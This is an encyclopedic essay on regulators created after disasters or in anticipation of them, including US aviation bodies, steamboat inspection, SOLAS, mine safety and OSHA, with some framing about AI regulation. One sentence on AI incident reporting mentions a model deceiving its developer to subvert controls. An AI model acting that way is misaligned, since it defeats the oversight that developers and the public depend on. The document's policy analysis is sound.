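# Regulatory Institutions Created After Disasters and Before Them

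## Crisis-driven and anticipatory institutions defined

A regulatory institution is a lasting public body or treaty organisation that sets, supervises or enforces the rules for an activity such as flying passengers, selling medicines or mining the seabed. Governments created many of the best-known ones, or gave them real authority, after a disaster, and set up a smaller number before anyone had been seriously harmed. Historians and political scientists have long been interested in how much the disasters mattered and how well the early bodies did without them. These questions now also interest people who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence before it does great damage.

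The usual account is that safety rules come only after people die. Pilots say that regulations are "written in blood", and AVweb's *In Case You Thought Airline Flying Was Always Safe, Consider 1958* describes a "tombstone mentality" in which rules usually follow deaths. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the US drug law of 1938, calls it "commonplace" in the field to say that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. The main rival explanation is capture theory, which holds that regulation serves the industry it governs. The tragedies cited include the Bhopal gas leak and the birth defects caused by thalidomide, but also Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*. Because the category is broad enough to include a novel, the claim that tragedies lead to regulation is hard to disprove.

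The same idea appears in the debate about AI. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recounts that the head of one leading AI company expects no government action before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" and considers that the best case. A newsletter post, *Warning shots*, objects that governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before any had been detonated. Governments did understand this, but they responded first by building the weapons.

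For the claim to hold as a rule, and not just describe some memorable cases, serious harm would have to come before the law nearly every time and be a reason it passed. The FDA, the US drug regulator, was already seeking a stronger law when Franklin Roosevelt took office, years before the Act of 1938, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's own history. Anyone who counts on a disaster to bring regulation also needs most disasters to do so. That condition already looks weak. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reports that many disasters never set off the kind of mobilisation that changes a government's agenda, and that school shootings in the US get a great deal of attention but seldom change policy.

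### Founding a body and arming it

A crisis-driven institution is one that a government created, or gave its main powers, after serious harm of the kind the institution is meant to prevent. An anticipatory institution is one that a government created before any such harm occurred. The first definition includes both creation and powers because an institution can receive its main powers decades after it is created.

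American aviation shows that regulators can be hard to classify as crisis-driven or anticipatory. In May 1926, President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act, which created the first federal regulator of civil flying. Today's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), attributes the Act to industry leaders who thought the aeroplane would never reach its commercial potential without federal action, and does not cite a crash as a cause. Thirty years later, on June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, and the FAA's *Brief History* acknowledges that the country had done little about the risk of midair collisions. Two more collisions, between civil and military aircraft, followed in the spring of 1958. That May, a senator introduced a bill to create an independent Federal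 Aviation Agency, and Congress passed it quickly.

Whether the FAA was crisis-driven depends on which of its powers count as the main ones. Pilot licensing and aircraft certification date from 1926, while the independent agency that combined the government's scattered aviation authorities dates from 1958. Even the 1958 law was only partly a reaction. In his message to Congress, described in FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, President Eisenhower said the law's purpose was to bring the aviation system safely into the jet age. American manufacturers had begun designing jet airliners only a few years before.

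The 1926 Act was not anticipatory in the strict sense either, since aeroplanes had been crashing for years and the Act itself provided for accident investigations. A body founded in calm is one whose creation was not driven by a particular disaster, even if the harm it addresses had already occurred. Far fewer bodies were founded before the harm first occurred.

### Binding and advisory powers

Binding powers are the legal authority to license, inspect, order, forbid or penalise. For example, a regulator that issues pilots' licences can also refuse one, and the applicant then cannot legally fly an aircraft.

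An advisory body can study, test or recommend but cannot compel. One example is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US. The NTSB says it has "no authority to regulate, fund" or take part in running any kind of transport. It began work in 1967, and Congress took it out of the Department of Transportation in 1974, reasoning that an accident might expose failings in the department's own work.

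Midair collisions show most clearly what that means in practice. After one killed 83 people in Indiana in 1969, the board recommended that the FAA develop a collision avoidance system for all civil aircraft. The FAA took another two decades to act, and did so only after Congress required it, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told a Senate committee in February 2026. In 2008 the board urged the rapid adoption of ADS-B In, equipment that shows a pilot the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast, but the FAA did not require it. In January 2025 a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The board calculated that ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact, compared with the 19.5 seconds of warning they had. It issued 50 recommendations. In September 2026 the board rated 11 of the FAA's 33 replies "unacceptable",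 and the FAA had still not said whether it would write an ADS-B In rule (Ryan, 2026, in *NTSB*).

People do listen to advisory bodies. NTSB (2007) reported an average acceptance rate of 82% for some 12,600 recommendations over 40 years, and AIN's *NTSB Marks 50th Anniversary* (2017) reported 80% for 14,500. These averages probably overstate the board's influence somewhat, since they count a cheap change of procedure the same as an expensive equipment rule. After a 2009 crash near Buffalo that killed 50 people, the board sent the FAA 25 recommendations and closed ten of them as unacceptably answered, about twice the average rate of refusal.

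### Focusing events, policy windows and warning shots

A focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed event that draws public and official attention to a problem. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later made the definition more precise so that researchers could measure it. Under Birkland's definition, an event may do harm or only reveal "the possibility of future harms", so it does not need victims. Birkland also writes of *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand which events will hold attention. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 fits the definition badly, even though it had killed more than two million people when they wrote, because it unfolded slowly and all over the world, and experts had expected something like it.

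A policy window is a short period in which a previously blocked law can pass. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 followed. The window lasts roughly as long as the public and the press pay attention to the disaster, and legislators can use up much of that time. After the Washington collision, the House and the Senate wrote competing bills, and committee leaders did not announce an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In until November 17, 2026, almost 22 months later. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reported that the leaders were still negotiating over military aircraft, and that the pilots' union and the victims' families wanted a law before that Congress ended.

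A warning shot is an event that makes a larger future danger believable while there is still time to act on it. The phrase is common in writing on AI and on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe), but people use it in contradictory ways. EA Forum's *Warning shot* reserves it for a global catastrophe that raises concern about later ones. The essayist Gwern, quoted by a commenter on the post *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, says that by definition "nothing bad happened that time". The definition here allows any number of casualties, including none, because that seems the only way to cover both uses.

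Gwern's other point, which is harder to rebut, is that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same event can look like a warning to one person and a minor, already patched bug to another. So whether an event was a warning shot depends partly on what its audience already believed.

### Collingridge's dilemma

If warnings are unreliable, the obvious alternative is to regulate early. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, gave the standard explanation of why this is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know the harms, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article,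 points to a political obstacle, the constituencies that form around an established technology and have an interest in keeping it as it is.

Crisis-driven institutions face the second half of this dilemma, and anticipatory ones the first, with two qualifications. A disaster can open a policy window, making late control easier for a while because legislators find it harder to oppose a new rule in front of victims' families. Early action can also stall when the danger is already known. The NTSB had identified the danger of midair collisions by 1969 and recommended ADS-B In by 2008, and American Airlines has since fitted it to more than 300 aircraft without any rule requiring it. Early action still lacked a decision by a body with the power to compel it.

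Collingridge did not think his dilemma made early control hopeless, and the rest of his work is largely about remedies. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers mention the dilemma far more often than they engage with that work. One remedy is corrigibility, which means preferring choices that people can reverse once they discover a mistake. Another is to keep several technical options open, for instance by building many small units instead of a few very large ones. He also thought that experience with similar decisions could help people avoid the biggest mistakes even when they knew little about the technology. These ideas make designing an early regulator much easier, because it would not need to predict the harm correctly if it could find out what was happening and change its rules easily.

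### Judging an institution that came early

Four questions separate early institutions that worked from those that merely existed:

1. *Was the body in place before serious harm?* The date on the statute is not enough. Lead time, the period between the decision to act and the point at which an institution can do its job, may run to years of hiring and rule-writing.
2. *Could it compel?* This is a matter of its legal powers, whatever its prestige.
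3. *Did the people it addressed obey it?* The NTSB's record shows that the answer can be mostly yes without any power to compel. The reverse can happen too, when a regulator has strong powers and does not use them.
4. *Did it cope when the technology arrived?* By 1956 the US had regulated civil flying for three decades, with binding powers from the start, and the growth in traffic still outran the arrangements for keeping aircraft apart.

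Good answers to all four still would not prove that the institution prevented anything. If a government sets up a regulator for a new technology and no disaster follows, the regulator may have stopped one, but the danger may also have been smaller than people feared, the companies may have been careful for their own reasons, or the disaster may not have happened yet. Failure is much easier to study because there is an event to reconstruct. After the crash near Washington, investigators could work out how many extra seconds of warning the jet's crew would have had, but nobody can do the same for a collision that never took place. This also skews the historical record toward laws that followed disasters, because there is no event to recount when a law may have prevented one.

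The same problem affects existing regulators. The Flight Safety Foundation, writing when the major US airlines had gone more than a decade without an accident, explained that a US regulator could count about $6.4 million in benefits for each life a new rule was projected to save, so a rule costing $640 million would need to save a projected hundred lives. As the safety record improves, fewer deaths remain for a new rule to prevent, and the FAA had barely managed to justify a long-awaited rule on pilot fatigue.

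Near misses partly solve this problem, because they provide evidence of danger without a disaster. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives the example of the US National Institutes of Health, which counts any escape of an organism from containment as an incident, even a spill that was never close to making anyone ill. A falling count is some evidence that precautions work, though it may only mean that laboratories have stopped reporting. The first AI laws will produce less of this evidence than they could. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that both the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), mostly require actual harm before a developer has to report. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights, the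 numbers that make up the trained system, does not count as a critical safety incident until it has led to death, injury or property damage. The only trigger the paper found that requires no confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls.

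## How a disaster turns into an agency

Roughly seven things must happen for a disaster to lead to a new regulator: the disaster occurs, the press and the public notice it, officials settle on a cause and on who is to blame, somebody has a proposal ready, the proposal's opponents lose ground, legislators vote for it, and the new body gets staff and money. Political scientists have theories about most of these steps, but no single theory covers them all. The founding of the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958 is a good test of these theories, partly because several of the steps happened out of order.

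### Getting noticed

In 1972 Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in how Americans respond to domestic problems. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, list its five stages, which are roughly these:

1. The problem exists, but the public has not discovered it.
2. People discover it with alarm and are enthusiastic about solving it.
3. They realise what real progress would cost.
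4. Their interest gradually declines.
5. The public has moved on, though the problem usually still gets more attention than it did before stage two.

Downs relied on impressions rather than data, and left it unclear whether the government acts before or after people notice the costs. The timing matters because an agency founded in stage two remains after the enthusiasm fades. Peters and Hogwood tested the idea on 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. This activity peaked with public concern or just after it. In the five policy areas that allowed a comparison, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before. But they grouped the changes by decade, and the New Deal and the Second World War account for some of the largest peaks. The study therefore supports a link between public concern and agency-building, but provides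 little evidence about disasters in particular.

Downs's cycle also does not explain why some disasters start it and others do not. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares the political outcomes of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In his model, as described in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, a disaster's rise on the political agenda depends on its news coverage, its deaths and damage, its scope, how many people mobilise to talk about it, and their attitude to existing policy. The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes because, according to the slides, earthquakes involve more politics.

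American midair collisions fit this picture fairly well. The FAA's historical chronology (FAA, 2022) lists 65 between 1950 and 1955. They went largely unnoticed because they involved small planes and killed few people at a time, according to *FAA's Silver Anniversary* (Milner and Garonzik, 1983). In January 1955 a company aircraft and a small TWA airliner collided over Cincinnati, killing 15. That collision worried the White House, but only the one over the Grand Canyon, between two of the largest airliners in service, held the public's attention for months.

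### Cause and blame

An accident puts pressure on a government only if people think the government could have prevented it. The details of the Grand Canyon collision made that easy to believe. FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* reconstructs the sequence. The TWA crew asked to climb from 19,000 to 21,000 feet, and controllers refused because a United flight was crossing at that height. The crew then asked to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds, and controllers agreed. This put the TWA aircraft at 21,000 feet anyway, under visual flight rules, which left the pilots responsible for avoiding other traffic. By about 10:13 a controller in Salt Lake City had reports from both aircraft that they were at 21,000 feet and expected to cross the same line at 10:31. The rules did not require the controller to warn the crews, and the controller did not. The aircraft collided at about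 10:31.

The official finding was much less pointed than this. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which then investigated air accidents, concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time but could not determine why. It listed possible factors, including clouds, the limits of human eyesight and sightseeing by the crews. It put inadequate facilities and too few staff in air traffic control last, and made no recommendations.

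The board's finding also came too late to start anything. Recovering the bodies took ten days, and less than a week later the head of the Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), which ran air traffic control, went to the Senate Appropriations Committee and got enough money for 82 long-range radars and a large expansion of the radio beacon network. The board's reconstruction of the collision appeared in *TIME* the following April. A formal finding probably matters more when people dispute the cause, but here another official group had already diagnosed the problem five months before the crash.

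### A plan already in the drawer

John Kingdon's 1984 theory explains why that head start was useful. Three "streams" run through government more or less separately, according to the summary in *From Disaster Risk Reduction to Policy Studies* by Olson, Ganapati and colleagues. They are problems that people want officials to deal with, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning whether decision-makers are willing, or feel forced, to act. Major change comes when the three meet, and a disaster often brings them together. On this view, a disaster supplies the problem and some of the political will, but someone else must already have written the policy.

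In 1948 a technical commission on aviation recommended replacing the airways' 1930s equipment with radar and modern radio beacons, in a system that civil and military aircraft would share. The Truman administration adopted the plan in 1949, but the money then went to the Korean War. In 1953 an official in the new Eisenhower administration reported that all was well. By 1955 the Civil Aeronautics Administration had the same staffing as in 1947, although airline passenger traffic had doubled since 1949. Controllers still worked out aircraft positions from radio reports and could not locate a plane to within five miles.

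After the Cincinnati collision and a run of long airport delays, Eisenhower appointed a group to look at the problem again. Milner and Garonzik date its findings to January 1956. The group considered the airways to be in acute crisis and the risk of midair collisions critical. It wanted a plan for how the government should organise aviation, and Eisenhower asked Edward Curtis to prepare one. In February, the director of the Flight Safety Foundation said that nothing worse could happen to aviation than a fatal collision between two large airliners. On June 25, five days before the Grand Canyon collision, a House subcommittee opened hearings on the federal role in aviation, including the state of air traffic control.

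The response to the collision depended closely on which plans were finished. The equipment programme had existed since 1948, and Congress paid for it within weeks. It seems fair to say that a collision that killed 15 people led to that programme, and one that killed 128 led Congress to fund it. Nobody had finished designing a new agency, and creating one took another two years. Curtis delivered a final report on May 10, 1957, recommending an independent Federal Aviation Agency, with a temporary board to handle modernisation until Congress could create it. The encyclopedia entry *Federal Aviation Act (1958)* gives a similar account, saying that reformers had wanted such a law since the early 1950s and that the Grand Canyon collision was the immediate reason for passing one. One case can't show how often disasters merely prompt lawmakers to pass bills that somebody had already drafted.

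### Opponents, votes and staff

Something must have blocked such an old plan. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered a general explanation, punctuated equilibrium, in 1993 and restated it in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* (2000). For long periods, a "policy monopoly", a small group of officials and interests, controls an area of policy. Rules about who may take part in decisions and a favourable public image of the policy sustain the monopoly. While both last, pressure for change meets counter-pressure, much as a thermostat corrects the temperature. Occasionally, attention to an issue reinforces itself instead. Politicians talk about the issue because the public is worried, which worries the public more, and the institutions that had kept policy stable may be reorganised.

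Aviation before 1956 looks like a monopoly of this kind, though a badly run one. The CAA sat inside the Department of Commerce, whose leaders repeatedly cut its budget. The CAB wrote the safety rules, and the CAA had to take disputes with the military to interdepartmental committees. In one dispute, the Navy and the Air Force wanted one navigation system and the CAA wanted another. A committee reported in 1955 that it could not agree. Airlines put off buying equipment until they knew which system would be chosen.

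All of these opponents remained after the collision, but their position became harder to defend. Negotiators reached a compromise on navigation in August 1956, although talks had begun before the crash and might have succeeded anyway. The CAA's budget for airway facilities rose from $16 million to $75 million in one year. In November 1957 the board of the airlines' trade association voted for an independent agency, so the largest companies it would regulate were now asking for it.

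By then Congress had committed to much of the reform. The Airways Modernization Act of August 14, 1957 set up Curtis's temporary board, which was due to expire on June 30, 1960, and called for a plan for an independent aviation authority by January 15, 1959. The two collisions of spring 1958 therefore happened while a reform process with a deadline was already under way. On April 21 an Air Force fighter struck a United airliner near Las Vegas, killing 49 people, and on May 20 a military trainer struck a Capital Airlines aircraft over Maryland, killing 12. Senator Mike Monroney introduced the bill on May 21, and by May 22 it had 33 cosponsors in the Senate. He had been holding hearings on the CAA's troubles since before the Grand Canyon collision.

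| Date | Step | Time from the Grand Canyon collision |
|---|---|---|
| January 1956 | Study group calls the collision risk critical | 5 months before |
| June 30, 1956 | Two airliners collide, 128 dead | – |
| July 1956 | CAA wins money for radars and beacons | under 3 weeks |
| May 10, 1957 | Curtis recommends an independent agency | 10 months |
| August 14, 1957 | Congress creates the temporary board | 13 months |
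| April 21 and May 20, 1958 | Two more collisions, 61 dead | almost 22 and 23 months |
| August 23, 1958 | Eisenhower signs the Federal Aviation Act | almost 26 months |
| December 31, 1958 | The agency takes up its full duties | 30 months |

The Act became law 95 days after the Maryland collision, which makes Congress look fast. But it came almost 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision and about ten years after the 1948 plan, though that plan concerned equipment and not a new agency. The law was coming anyway, and the 1958 collisions probably sped it up by some months, since Eisenhower signed it almost five months before the plan for it was due. Jets also added to the pressure for a law. Boeing already had more than $500 million in advance orders for the 707 in 1956, and Pan American began flying it to Paris in October 1958.

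The last step, setting up a working agency, was unusually easy because the new agency took over the CAA's organisation and the CAB's safety rule-writers. It was fully operating 130 days after the law was signed. Nobody else in the executive branch could overrule the agency's Administrator on safety, which gave the position unusual independence.

Part of the remedy did not need a new agency. In May 1958 the CAB used its existing powers to let the CAA ban visual flying on chosen high-altitude routes regardless of the weather, and in June the CAA named the first five. The ban addressed the kind of flying that had led to the Grand Canyon collision. The two bodies could presumably have imposed it sooner with the radars and controllers to run such routes.

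### The NTSB as a harder case

The National Transportation Safety Board fits the chain from disaster to agency much less well than its job of investigating disasters suggests.

Its predecessor, the Air Safety Board, is a better example of an investigator created in response to crashes. A crash in 1931 killed the football coach Knute Rockne and led to public calls for stronger federal oversight, and another in 1935 killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 then created the three-member board to investigate accidents and recommend ways to prevent them. The board lasted until 1940, when Roosevelt reorganised civil aviation and moved accident investigation to the CAB. The Act of 1958 left it there.

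The NTSB came out of a later reorganisation. President Johnson thought the country lacked a coordinated transport system and wanted one department to run federal transport policy. The FAA says he argued that a modern transport system was essential to the economy, employment, living standards and national defence. He signed the law on October 15, 1966, and the department and the board both began work on April 1, 1967. NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* says Congress reasoned that a single organisation with a clear mission could promote safety more effectively. AIN reports that the board's first 185 employees came from the CAB's Bureau of Safety, so it began largely as an existing office with a new name and a wider remit.

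AIN also links the board indirectly to the Grand Canyon collision, because the 1958 Act laid out a framework that Congress later used for the board. The link is weak, since the CAB had been investigating accidents for 16 years before the collision and the 1958 Act simply let it continue. There was no obvious trigger closer to the board's creation either. The FAA's list of airliner collisions has only one in the United States between the end of 1960 and the 1966 law, and it killed four people. There were other kinds of crash in those years, but none of these accounts gives one as a reason for the board.

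The NTSB became independent in 1974 for a different reason: it was awkward for the board to investigate its own department. Congress had tried to protect the board from the start by making its decisions final within the government, so that only a court could overturn them. But the reference article *National Transportation Safety Board* explains that the board often ended up investigating the FAA, which belonged to the same department. EBSCO's *National Transportation Safety Board and Forensics* adds that the early board was open to political manipulation but gives no example, so political interference is a plausible but poorly supported motive. A crash that these short histories omit may also have contributed to the 1974 law. On the available evidence, though, no disaster prompted the NTSB's founding, and accidents led to its independence mainly by showing how often it had to examine its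 own department's work.

### Where the chain breaks

The process probably fails most often at the first step, getting attention for the disaster. Of the dozens of midair collisions in the early 1950s, only the one over Cincinnati seems to have changed anything in Washington, and it changed only what the White House was willing to study. Nobody has a good count of how often disasters of all kinds fail to attract attention, partly because of how researchers choose their cases. Olson and colleagues cite Birkland's complaint that researchers tend to start from a major policy change and work back to find a focusing event. This method misses disasters that didn't lead to a major policy change.

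A disaster can also draw attention to relief rather than regulation. Birkland found that congressional witnesses discussing a specific earthquake talked mostly about disaster relief, while those with no particular earthquake in mind talked mostly about the federal programme for reducing earthquake hazards. For hurricanes, relief was the main subject in both cases. Legislators who hear mostly about relief can respond fully and generously without creating or strengthening any regulator.

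The process can also stall after a plan has been made. The 1948 airways plan had official approval and addressed a well-understood problem, but it went mostly unfunded until 1956. Sometimes legislators leave the agency that failed to reform itself. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress passed a 70-page law making extensive changes to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). But after Hurricane Maria devastated Puerto Rico in 2017, with an official death toll of 2,975, Congress largely left FEMA to correct itself. The only law it passed about the agency was one page long and dealt with modernising its grant systems.

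## Safety agencies born of disasters at sea, at work, in the environment and in finance

American aviation got an independent regulator only after several collisions. Shipping, mining, chemicals and banking have similar histories. Governments usually acted within about two years of the disaster that people now associate with the law, but this makes them look quicker than they were, because that disaster often followed earlier ones, and sometimes an earlier law that had not worked.

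### Steamboats

Steamboats were the first industry that Congress used its power over interstate commerce to regulate closely, according to Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*. Their boilers often exploded, with the first major explosion on the *Washington* in 1816. In 1824 the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour and killed 13 people, but a bill in the House did not become law. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60. The government then paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst, but an inspection bill failed in 1832, according to Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*.

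Three steamers, the *Oronoko*, the *Moselle* and the *Pulaski*, exploded in the spring of 1838. More than 300 people died, according to Voulgaris's *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*. The Senate had already passed a bill, and the *Moselle* explosion prompted the House to act. The bill became law on July 7, ten weeks after the *Moselle* exploded.

The U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* created no agency. An owner who needed an inspection asked the local federal judge to appoint an inspector, then paid the inspector five dollars to examine the hull or the boilers. The Act did not define a sound boiler and relied mostly on punishment after accidents. A captain, pilot or engineer whose negligence killed somebody was guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years' hard labour. In a lawsuit, an explosion counted as evidence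 of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise.

Ten years later the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, collected complaints about the Act, which Mashaw summarises. Steamboats called at many ports, so captains could pick the most lenient inspector, and inspectors competed for the fees. The judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the inspectors they appointed. Juries would not convict an engineer of manslaughter for ordinary carelessness. Prosecutors brought only 18 cases in the first decade and won nine, and six of those convicted escaped some or all of the penalty.

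Two of the technical rules may have made travel more dangerous. Crews had to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which could apparently set off an explosion in some conditions. They also had to steer with iron rods or chains instead of rope. This made the boats so hard to manoeuvre that Congress dropped the rule in 1843.

A second law followed in August 1852, after another run of explosions. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts more than 700 deaths in the eight months before it passed, while Voulgaris spreads a similar number over the years from 1847 to 1852. This time the U.S. Congress put nine supervising inspectors in charge, each on a salary of $1,500 a year, and required the President to choose them for their knowledge of steam navigation. Local inspectors also received salaries, so they no longer depended on the owners' fees. Their main duties and powers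 were as follows:

- They tested every passenger steamer's boilers once a year by filling them with water under pressure, normally to about one and a half times the pressure allowed in service.
- They licensed pilots and engineers for a year at a time, and could revoke a licence for negligence.
- They could order repairs between annual inspections.
- They could summon witnesses and question them under oath.

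The supervising inspectors met as a board at least once a year and wrote rules. In March 1853 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that the Cincinnati inspectors had investigated a collision in fog between two steamers on the Ohio. They suspended the pilots' licences because the pilots had not sounded their bells and whistles every two minutes, as the board's new rules required. By 1855 the owners of steamers that the law did not cover were also asking for inspections.

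The government's figures showed 1,571 deaths in the five years before the Act and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it. Mashaw warns that the earlier figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. If newspapers exaggerated as much before 1852, deaths actually fell from about 800 to 315, which is still impressive given that traffic was growing.

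Langlois and colleagues calculated boiler explosions per million person-miles on the western rivers to account for the growth in traffic. The 1838 Act had no measurable effect on this rate, but the 1852 Act had a large one. The rate had already been falling since the 1820s, as builders improved their boilers and crews learned how to run them. The economists projected that trend forward to estimate the rate without the 1852 Act. The actual rate was 77% below the projection in 1853, but only 42% below it in 1860. The Act seems to have brought forward by several years an improvement that was already under way, since the rate in 1853 was lower than the trend would have produced by 1860.

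Even this may overstate the law's effect, because a pump that kept boilers full while boats were docked, when most explosions happened, came into wide use just before 1852. The economists suggest that the government's research on boilers may have improved safety more than its regulation did.

The 1852 Act also left gaps, since it covered only passenger steamers and put nobody in charge of the nine supervisors. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, over six times its legal limit, and perhaps 1,800 died. Congress took six more years to appoint a head for the service and extend it to other steam vessels. Stronger powers did not guarantee good inspections. In 1904, a month after passing inspection, the *General Slocum* burned in New York's East River, killing more than 1,000 people.

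### The *Titanic*

The *Titanic* sank on April 15, 1912, killing more than 1,500 people. It had lifeboat places for 1,176 of the roughly 2,200 people aboard, which complied with British rules. Khan (2017), in *The International Ice Patrol*, notes that neither the American nor the British inquiry could find anyone legally negligent, because the law required so little.

Ice was a familiar danger that had sunk at least 14 ships and badly damaged 40 between 1882 and 1890. Governments had discussed common safety rules at a conference in Washington in 1889, but Britain preferred to write its own and invite other countries to adopt them. The closest thing to an international rule on routes was a private agreement from 1898, in which five steamship companies promised to keep to fixed lanes across the North Atlantic. A US naval officer had proposed such lanes in 1855, after a collision in fog killed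 more than 300 people.

Shipping lines and the US government first responded to the sinking of the *Titanic* without a treaty. Within weeks, every major North Atlantic line was advertising lifeboats for everyone aboard. The US Navy sent two cruisers to look for icebergs and warn passing ships. In August 1912, Congress passed the Radio Act, which followed the disaster report's recommendations, according to the Library of Congress (2024). The act required radio operators to hold a federal licence and ships to listen constantly for distress signals.

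Twenty-one months after the Titanic sank, delegates from 19 countries at a conference in London produced the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), dated January 20, 1914. According to the National Archives' *Record revealed*, the treaty's main requirements included lifeboat places and lifejackets for all, continuous radio watches on the larger classes of ship, crew drills, and regular inspections leading to a yearly certificate.

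The first Safety of Life at Sea convention never took effect. Trade Only Today (2014) reports that only five countries had signed it when the First World War broke out. Governments agreed a second version in 1929, and the one in force today dates from 1974. *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*, a page by the UN's shipping agency, IMO, explains that amendments to the current version take effect on a set date unless enough countries object, so they no longer have to wait for each government to approve them.

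The ice patrol did much better than the treaty that endorsed it. It was at sea before the delegates met, and the US Coast Guard still runs it, with money from 13 countries. Its job was also easier, since it only had to find icebergs and report where they were. Khan points out that shipping companies unanimously approved of the early patrols, which cost them nothing. They disliked taking longer routes to avoid ice. The conference considered making governments responsible for choosing and enforcing shipping lanes, but only required companies to announce their planned routes.

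### Factories and mines

On March 25, 1911, a fire at the Triangle Waist Company, a clothing factory in New York City, killed 146 workers, most of them girls and young women. Some found the exits locked, and the fire department's ladders reached only the seventh floor of the ten-storey building. New York set up a Factory Investigating Commission 97 days later. The U.S. Department of Labor's *The New York Factory Investigating Commission* describes the commission's work in unusual detail.

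The commission could make witnesses testify but could only recommend laws. It held 59 hearings, and its staff investigated 3,385 workplaces. Its lawyer thought industrial disease was a greater danger than fire, so the commission looked closely at trades in which workers handled lead, arsenic and other poisons. Between 1912 and 1914 the legislature passed 13 of the 17 bills the commission submitted. The department counts 20 safety and health laws, while PBS's *How the Triangle Shirtwaist Factory Fire Transformed Labor* counts 33, including other labour reforms.

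The commission most likely succeeded because its chairman, Robert Wagner, led the state senate and its vice-chairman, Al Smith, was a leader in the other chamber, so the people making the recommendations could also get them passed. But the opposition regrouped, and employers attacked the new code as costly and impractical. By 1915 the legislature was passing bills to weaken it, and the governor vetoed all but one of them.

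The New York State Department of Labor dates from 1901, before the Triangle factory fire, although the department's *Our History* describes it as "Born from Fire!" The factory's locked exits were already illegal, so the fire exposed poor enforcement as well as gaps in the law.

Coal miners waited much longer. In December 1907 an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed 362 men and boys, in a decade when more than 2,000 American coal miners were dying each year. In 1910 Congress created the Bureau of Mines to conduct research and reduce accidents, according to the federal mine safety agency, MSHA. The bureau had no right to inspect mines until 1941. After an explosion at West Frankfort, Illinois, killed 119 miners in 1951, Congress passed a law in 1952 that President Truman signed while denouncing its shortcomings. The law let inspectors order miners out of immediate danger, but it set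 no fines for companies that broke its safety rules. The West Virginia encyclopedia e-WV says that lobbying by coal companies had seriously weakened each attempt to protect miners.

On November 20, 1968, another explosion killed 78 miners at Farmington, a few miles from Monongah. President Nixon signed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act 13 months later. According to MSHA's *1969 Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act Passed*, the act required four inspections a year for underground mines and two for surface mines, and it set compulsory fines for every violation and criminal penalties for deliberate ones. Inspectors could also shut mines down. In 1977 Congress strengthened the law again and created MSHA to enforce it.

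Farmington killed far fewer people than Monongah, so the number of deaths does not explain why this law was strong. West Virginia Public Broadcasting stresses that Americans watched the disaster on national television and a congressman paid for hundreds of miners and Farmington widows to protest in Washington. Doctors were also campaigning over black lung, a disease caused by breathing coal dust, and 40,000 miners went on strike in early 1969. The Act limited dust and compensated miners with the disease. The explosion cannot have been the reason for those provisions, though it may well have helped them pass.

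The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which covers most other American workplaces, was not created in response to a single disaster. Nixon signed the law creating it on December 29, 1970. By the usual estimate at the time, about 14,000 workers died on the job each year, mostly in accidents too small to make national news. President Johnson had proposed a similar law in 1968, but it failed. Labour unions kept pressing for one, and Farmington probably helped by drawing attention to workplace deaths in general. The new agency could set compulsory standards, inspect workplaces and propose fines. PBS traces OSHA's origins to the reforms that followed the Triangle fire, many of which became federal law in the 1930s, but the fire happened 59 years before OSHA's founding law, too early to count as the trigger.

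### Oil, waste and chemicals

On January 28, 1969, a well blew out beneath an oil platform off Santa Barbara, California, and spilled roughly 80,000 to 100,000 barrels of oil. Nobody died, but television showed blackened beaches and dying seabirds. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened 22 months later, on December 2, 1970.

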